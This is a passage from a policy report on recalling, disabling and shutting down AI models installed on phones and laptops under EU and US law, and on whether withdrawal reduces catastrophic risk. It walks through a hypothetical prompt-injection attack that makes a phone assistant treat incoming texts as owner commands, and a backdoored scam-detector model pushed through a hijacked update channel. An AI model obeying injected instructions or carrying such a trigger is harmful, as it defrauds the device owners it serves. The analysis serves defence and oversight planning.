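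6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²³ operations

This is above the guideline but far below 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes a model poses a "systemic risk". The Commission would therefore probably have to base a recall on the ordinary duties of model providers, which concern documentation and copyright. Article 93 allows a recall where it is "necessary and appropriate", but it would be hard to justify recalling a model from 100 million phones because its documentation was incomplete.

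Image generators are the most immediately affected. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if users can reliably get such pictures from it without much technical work and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include ways to correct misuse that people report. Under the amendment's preamble, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A vendor that can send a corrected image model to every phone would presumably have to do more than one that published its weights and cannot change the copies.

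### Product-safety recalls

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied to consumer products since December 2024. Its definition of recall, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Recall*, covers measures to get back a product that consumers already have. The regulation doesn't mention disablement. The AI Act's definition of recall does, but it doesn't mention consumers.

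A phone is clearly a product, but it is more debatable whether a separately downloaded model is one, since the regulation refers to an "item". Other EU laws already cover phone safety, but the regulation's recall rules apply where those laws have no equivalent.

The regulation covers risks to health and safety. A model that misread the dose on a medicine label might be covered, but one that invented news headlines probably wouldn't. The vendor could usually correct a dangerous model with an update instead of recalling the phones. If it does recall them, it must notify every affected customer it can identify and offer "an effective, cost-free and timely remedy" (regulation text reproduced in *Recalls, remedies and penalties*). This remedy is in addition to the rights buyers have when an advertised function disappears.

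### Liability for software the vendor still controls

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may give vendors a stronger incentive to withdraw a model than the rules that require withdrawal, though it doesn't itself require this. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date.

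Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. Under the new directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that is still within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, directly or through another company. Almost every vendor of an on-device model has this ability.

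Suppose a phone's assistant starts misreading medicine labels after an update in March 2027. The vendor learns of this in May but does nothing, and in July someone takes a wrong dose and is injured. The vendor can't argue that the phone was safe when it left the shop. If the vendor had instead released a correction in May and the owner had refused to install it, the vendor would have a much better defence. The preamble treats an update the owner doesn't install as beyond the manufacturer's control, and a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was negligent.

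The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost savings because a scam detector failed would need another legal basis for a claim. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A vendor might want to give up its ability to update old phones, because keeping that control can prolong its liability. Other laws limit this incentive, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027. It will require manufacturers to fix security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years.

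### California's "full shutdown"

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training of the model, the model itself and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, as long as the developer controlled them. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the bill did not define control.

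The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The phone model in the earlier calculation falls below the first threshold by a factor of about 370. If a model that large had run on phones, its developer would have needed to know whether it "controlled" a copy on a customer's phone that accepts the developer's updates.

There is a good case that the bill's shutdown requirement covered copies on phones. The developer decides which version the phone runs, can replace it overnight and may be able to switch it off. The owner's only control is often to refuse updates. This reading also fits the bill's purpose, because if a model were dangerous enough to shut down, it would be strange to stop the copies in the developer's data centre and leave running 100 million others that the developer could also stop.

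Copies on phones are arguably outside the developer's control, because the customer owns the phone and can turn it off, disconnect it or block its updates. An employer may be able to overrule both the customer and the developer. An early draft of the bill defined a shutdown by the computers and storage devices in someone's custody, control or possession, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of data centres. A shutdown also had to stop every copy the developer controlled. If that included copies on phones, a single phone the developer couldn't reach could have put it in breach.

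To avoid this result, a law could treat a copy as controlled if the developer released it with a way to stop it remotely, and require the developer to make reasonable efforts to do so. The bill contained no such test, and developers could have avoided this one by releasing models without a remote off switch. Treating a copy as controlled only while it responds to the developer would be less workable, because any copy that failed to stop would no longer count and every shutdown would succeed by definition.

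Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court will settle the question. One of his objections was that it regulated models by size and cost, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### What later American laws require

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, without a shutdown requirement. It requires large developers of frontier models, which it also defines by the 10²⁶ threshold, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

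New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to be similar to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like California's law, it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

A developer could comply with both laws by reporting that a model was dangerous and describing its own response, even if it couldn't stop any installed copy from running. The AI models that run on today's phones are too small to fall under either law.

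### How many devices a vendor would have to reach

None of these laws sets a percentage of devices that a withdrawal must reach. Their wording implies quite different standards.

| Duty | What the vendor has to do | Effect of copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal in the EU sense | Stop supplying the model | None, because installed copies don't count |
| Correction or recall under Article 79 | Take "all appropriate corrective action" on all the systems concerned | Depends on what the authority considers appropriate |
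| Product-safety recall | Notify the affected customers it can identify and offer a remedy | Probably no breach if customers ignore a proper notice |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people for damage | Each copy can lead to a claim |
| Full shutdown under SB 1047 | Stop every copy it controls | A breach, if the developer controls them |

The AI Act defines both withdrawal and recall as measures "aiming" at a result, so an incomplete recall still meets the definition. But an authority that found millions of copies still running could reasonably conclude that the vendor had not taken all appropriate action.

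The deadline of 15 working days is about three weeks. In the earlier example of a vendor with 500 million copies, an order to disable the model would reach about 95% of them in that time, leaving 26 million. A replacement that took five days to prepare would reach about 89%, leaving 55 million. The law is more sensibly read as requiring the vendor to send the order promptly, keep sending it to devices that reconnect and stop offering the old model, since neither method would reach every copy by the deadline.

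An authority could make its order easier to check by setting its own figure. For example, it might require the vendor to disable the model on 99% of the devices that contacted the vendor's servers during the three weeks, and to report separately how many known devices had not connected. The vendor could meet that target without tracking down every unused phone, and the count of unconnected devices would give the authority some idea of how many copies might still be in use.

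## Whether being able to withdraw on-device models matters for catastrophic risk

The laws on withdrawal mostly deal with faults that harm people one at a time, but some researchers worry about AI causing harm on a much larger scale. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, use "catastrophic risk" to mean something like several million deaths or severe disruption to the world's political order. Withdrawing models from phones and laptops would reduce that risk only if four things are true:

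1. On-device models become capable enough to contribute to harm on that scale.
2. The vendor can still reach the copies that do the harm.
3. Somebody notices the danger in time.
4. The withdrawal spreads faster than the harm.

If any of these is false, a vendor may still want to withdraw models with ordinary faults, but doing so won't do much to prevent a catastrophe.

### How capable the models are

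The best recent measurements for phones are in *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It gives results for 41 compressed versions of models that fit in 8 GB of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B scored highest on a set of graduate-level science questions, at 79%. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the same questions in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 85% in August 2025. The testing conditions may have differed, but a phone-sized model now seems to do about as well on these questions as the best models of early 2025.

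The gap is much wider on other tasks. No phone-sized model got more than 15% of the answers right in a test of factual knowledge. Small models rarely finish long tasks with many steps, so Artificial Analysis left those tests out. The models can also be slow. When the testers limited each answer to what an iPhone 17 Pro could generate in a minute, the average score of Qwen3.5 9B's reasoning version fell from 61 to 14. An attacker could wait longer or run the model on a faster computer.

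These are open-weight models, not the ones that come with phones. But Google based the larger version of Gemini Nano 4 on Gemma 4 E4B, which scored within two points of Qwen's 61, so the results are probably a fair guide to Nano.

Laptops can run stronger models. In April 2026, two open-weight models that can run on a MacBook after compression scored 42 and 39 on Artificial Analysis' general index, while the best models from any company scored 57 (*Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence*, 2026). They matched the scores of GPT-5, then eight months old, at its medium and low effort settings. The laptop models were much worse at recalling facts. In August, Willison (2026) reported a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer model of similar size. Artificial Analysis revises its index, so the real improvement may be less than ten points.

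Epoch AI estimated, from data up to August 2025, that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The practical gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to the tests. If this gap persists, a dangerous ability that first appears in a company's data centre could be available on a powerful home computer about a year later, and on a phone some time after that. Abilities that depend on obscure technical facts may take longer to arrive, since small models are worst at those.

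A model with permission to act can also do harm without being especially clever. The phone versions of Gemma 4 can autonomously use tools such as Wikipedia and interactive maps, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. Apple's on-device model can call functions that app developers provide. The best phone-sized model passed 77% of Artificial Analysis' tool-use tests.

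Apple uses a model on its servers for its most demanding work with tools, and can switch that model off for everyone at once. The most capable assistants are therefore the easiest to stop, but that will change if companies move this work onto phones.

### Which copies would do the harm

Someone who wanted help with an attack would have little reason to use the model that came with their phone. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The average difference was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An attacker could run one of these models on rented hardware, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. This is a strong objection to the second premise, but it applies only to deliberate misuse. On-device models can also harm owners who have done nothing wrong,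 and hundreds of millions of devices with identical weights may share a single flaw.

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets a stranger control it. If 140 million phones each had a different assistant, about 1.4 million would be vulnerable, but an attacker would have to find each flaw separately. If all the phones had the same assistant, there would be a 99% chance that none was vulnerable and a 1% chance that all were. The average number of vulnerable phones is the same, but an attacker who finds the shared flaw can use it on all 140 million. The attacker can also practise on their own phone first, without the vendor seeing failed attempts.

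Real phones are less uniform than this, because they have different versions of the model and apps give it different permissions. An attack that works through the keyboard may not work through the voice recorder. Still, a single flaw could affect a great many phones, and most of their owners would be glad to have the vendor fix it.

### Noticing the danger

Apple took 56 days to suspend its false news summaries, and Google took about four months to disable the feature that leaked sound from phones. Outsiders found both problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies monitor what people type into their models and what comes out, but a vendor can't do this if the text never leaves the phone.

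Their other suggestions are easier to apply to on-device models: retesting models after release, letting outside researchers look for faults, and collecting reports from users and the news. Because all copies of a model share the same weights, the vendor can learn about all of them by testing one in its laboratory. It also needs to keep testing old versions, because people may find new ways to use a model long after its release, such as connecting it to better tools, and these could make it unsafe.

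Retesting works best for dangers that someone has thought to test for. It could easily miss a flaw that appears only in response to one odd sentence. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that patient attackers can space out their actions so that no one connects them. This would be particularly hard to detect on phones, because each phone holds only a small part of the evidence.

### A flaw in a widely used assistant

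Suppose an assistant on 140 million phones can read and send messages and make payments. Criminals find a sentence that makes the assistant treat an incoming text as an instruction from the owner, a trick known as prompt injection. They send the sentence to 1% of the phones every day, and it always works on phones where the assistant is still running.

Once the vendor learns of this, it can disable the assistant immediately or prepare a replacement and start sending it on day 5. The table uses the response times from the earlier example with 500 million copies. If the vendor orders the assistant disabled, the average phone stays exposed for about 3.1 of the first 30 days. This is 0.80 × 0.72 + 0.17 × 9.6 + 0.03 × 30, where the terms are for phones in regular use, phones in occasional use and phones that never respond.

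| Vendor's response | Average exposure in 30 days | Attacks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 42 million |
| Replacement from day 5 | 10.5 days | 15 million |
| Immediate order to disable | 3.1 days | 4.3 million |

The order to disable the assistant prevents about 90% of the attacks. The real figure might be higher, because many of the phones that never respond are switched off and can't receive the criminals' message either. Withdrawal works well against a shared flaw mainly because the vendor can also reach most of the phones that attackers can reach.

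The result depends heavily on how soon the vendor finds out. If it takes three days, 4.2 million attacks happen before the order, and if it takes 56 days, as with Apple's news summaries, 78 million do. People would probably notice missing money sooner than a false headline.

It also depends on how the attack spreads. Suppose the message makes each assistant forward it to the owner's contacts. If the number of phones sending it doubles every *d* days, and the vendor's order halves that number every *h* days, then each day it changes by a factor of about

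2^(1/*d* − 1/*h*)

If *h* is half a day, an attack that doubles every two days shrinks by almost two thirds each day after the order goes out. An attack that doubles every hour could spread from 100 phones to all 140 million in about 20 hours, too fast for the order to stop it.

In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues cite this as an example of a fast failure and suggest automatic responses for such cases. On a phone, the assistant's software could lock itself after sending the same message to 20 people, without waiting for an order. Phone networks and messaging companies could also block the message.

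Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Stealing from millions of people would be an enormous crime but would fall well short of the definition above. If assistants on most of a country's phones erased data or flooded the emergency services with calls on the same day, that would come closer. Today's on-device assistants probably don't have enough permissions for such an attack, but vendors are working to make them more useful by letting them do more.

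### A model that helps with weapons

Now suppose researchers discover that the same model, given the right prompts, can help someone make a biological weapon. The vendor sends a command to disable it, and again the command works on 90% of the phones within a few days.

Withdrawing a model does much less good when the danger comes from a few people who want its help. Some may already have the instructions they need. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a user has received the design for a dangerous pathogen and shared it widely, containment of that incident has failed, although new restrictions can still prevent other incidents. Others can keep the phone offline, copy the weights or switch to an open-weight model. They may also infer from the withdrawal which model is worth keeping.

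A calculation with invented numbers shows how different this is from the first scenario. Suppose 140 of the 140 million owners want to make a weapon. If the model disappears, 126 of them give up. They weren't very competent, and each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding with the model's help. The other 14 are more skilled, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, and they find a way to keep using the model or an equally good one.

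| | People still trying | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 140 | 1.5% |
| After the withdrawal | 14 | 1.4% |

The withdrawal stops 90% of the people but removes only about 8% of the risk. With the scam messages, stopping 90% of the copies prevented about 90% of the harm because every copy was about equally dangerous.

Withdrawal would help more if no open-weight model had the same ability and the weights were hard to copy from a phone, because some of the 14 would then lose access. The vendor could make this more likely by replacing the model in an ordinary update before anyone published the problem. But on-device models are currently weaker than the best open ones, so a phone model is unlikely to be the only one with a given dangerous ability. Testing it for dangerous abilities before release would do far more good than recalling it afterwards.

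### Planning before something goes wrong

O'Brien and colleagues' report, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is still the main work on how AI companies should prepare to restrict a model after release. They argue that testing before release will miss some dangers, so developers need a prepared set of "deployment corrections". The report covers models that companies offer through their own servers and excludes those with published weights, for which they consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable".

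The vendor of a closed model on a phone can usually send it updates, but doesn't handle each request. The report's five kinds of correction would therefore work differently on a phone.

| Correction | On the company's servers | On a phone or laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account | Difficult if the model works without an account |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Possible in the runtime, but the owner may get around it |
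| Limit abilities | Filter dangerous answers | Send a new filter or new weights |
| Restrict uses | Ban risky applications | Stop certain apps from calling the model |
| Shut down | Stop offering the model | Disable or delete the copies that respond |

O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance what would trigger each correction and who can order it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. The security team's leader shuts it down before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan allows it. An on-device vendor could give its security team similar authority. That could save more time than a faster update system, since most of the delay in the Apple and Google cases came before the company decided to act.

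The report recommends warning customers who depend on the model for safety and arranging a substitute. On a phone, a list of known scam numbers could replace a disabled scam detector. The report also recommends contracts that require any partner holding the weights to carry out the developer's corrections. This could matter for Apple, which says it built its 2026 models in collaboration with Google. If Google found a fault in something the companies shared, Apple would presumably have to fix the copies on iPhones.

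Companies also have reasons not to withdraw a model, since they may lose customers to a less cautious competitor and other companies' products may stop working. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that do have many dependents. Gemini Nano and Apple's on-device model, which other developers' apps can use, already have many dependents.

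Cloud providers may also be able to stop a dangerous model running in a data centre if its developer won't or can't. A model running on a phone has no cloud provider that could do this.

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treats deployment corrections as one of several layers of defence. It adds that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring, which on-device models largely lack because of their privacy protections. A vendor could partly make up for this by logging which version each phone has, without recording what people write.

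### When the update channel is the danger

A system that lets a vendor change the model on 140 million phones would also be valuable to criminals and governments. In the SolarWinds attack, which O'Brien and colleagues describe, intruders hijacked a software company's update process and sent malicious code to thousands of its customers, who had installed their updates as security experts recommend.

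An attacker would need Google's signing key and a way to deliver the file to send a false version of Gemini Nano to Chrome. A false model would be hard to notice. For example, the attacker could train a scam detector to behave normally except on messages containing a certain word, which it would let through. Recovering from a stolen key might also be slow. Chrome derives the component's identifier from the key, so Google would presumably have to update the browser before it could switch to a new key.

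A government could use the update channel without stealing anything, by ordering the company to cooperate. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to create and sign software to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. A government that wanted to control the news might order a company to supply a summariser that left out certain subjects. Remote settings that can target one country would make this easier.

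The vendor could also delete a model by mistake, and the order could in principle reach many more devices than CrowdStrike's faulty file did. The devices would still start, but their owners could be without scam detection for days.

Most of these dangers already exist, because vendors need update channels to fix security flaws. An attacker who controls one can probably do worse than delete a language model, so using the same channel to withdraw models adds little risk. An emergency route that skips the usual tests and staged rollout adds more. Making devices regularly renew their permission to run a model also adds more, because an attacker who blocked the renewal server for long enough could stop the model everywhere.

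### Public logs and limited powers

One published safeguard is a public log of software releases. Before sending out a new version, the vendor adds the version's hash to the log, which anyone can read and nobody can alter without being detected. The device installs the version only if it comes with proof that the hash is in the log. Because the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, the proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

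Google keeps a log of this kind for the system software on its Pixel phones. Apple has one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger AI models, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers running software listed in the log. There seems to be no equivalent for the weights of Gemini Nano or Apple's on-device models.

A log makes it hard to give one person, or one country, a secret version of a model. It doesn't prevent the vendor from publishing a bad version, and it helps only if someone checks it. Outsiders would struggle to tell from a hash, or even from the weights, whether a new model had a hidden purpose, but they would know that it existed and could ask the vendor to explain it. The log needn't give the reason for a release, so a vendor could still fix a dangerous model before announcing what was wrong.

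Vendors can also require several keys to sign a release. With The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, they can require signatures from any three of five keyholders. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of three or more being stolen that year would be about 1 in 100,000. The real chance is higher, since an intruder who gets one key may well get others, but it should still be much lower than with a single key. The rule can slow down an urgent release, because three keyholders have to be reached, possibly in the middle of the night.

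A vendor could reduce that delay by, for example, letting one keyholder disable a model for three days but requiring three keyholders to replace it, delete it or extend the order. A thief with one key could then interrupt people's summaries for a few days but couldn't put a new model on their phones. In the scam-message example, three days would be enough to stop the assistant on most phones in regular use while the vendor found the other keyholders.
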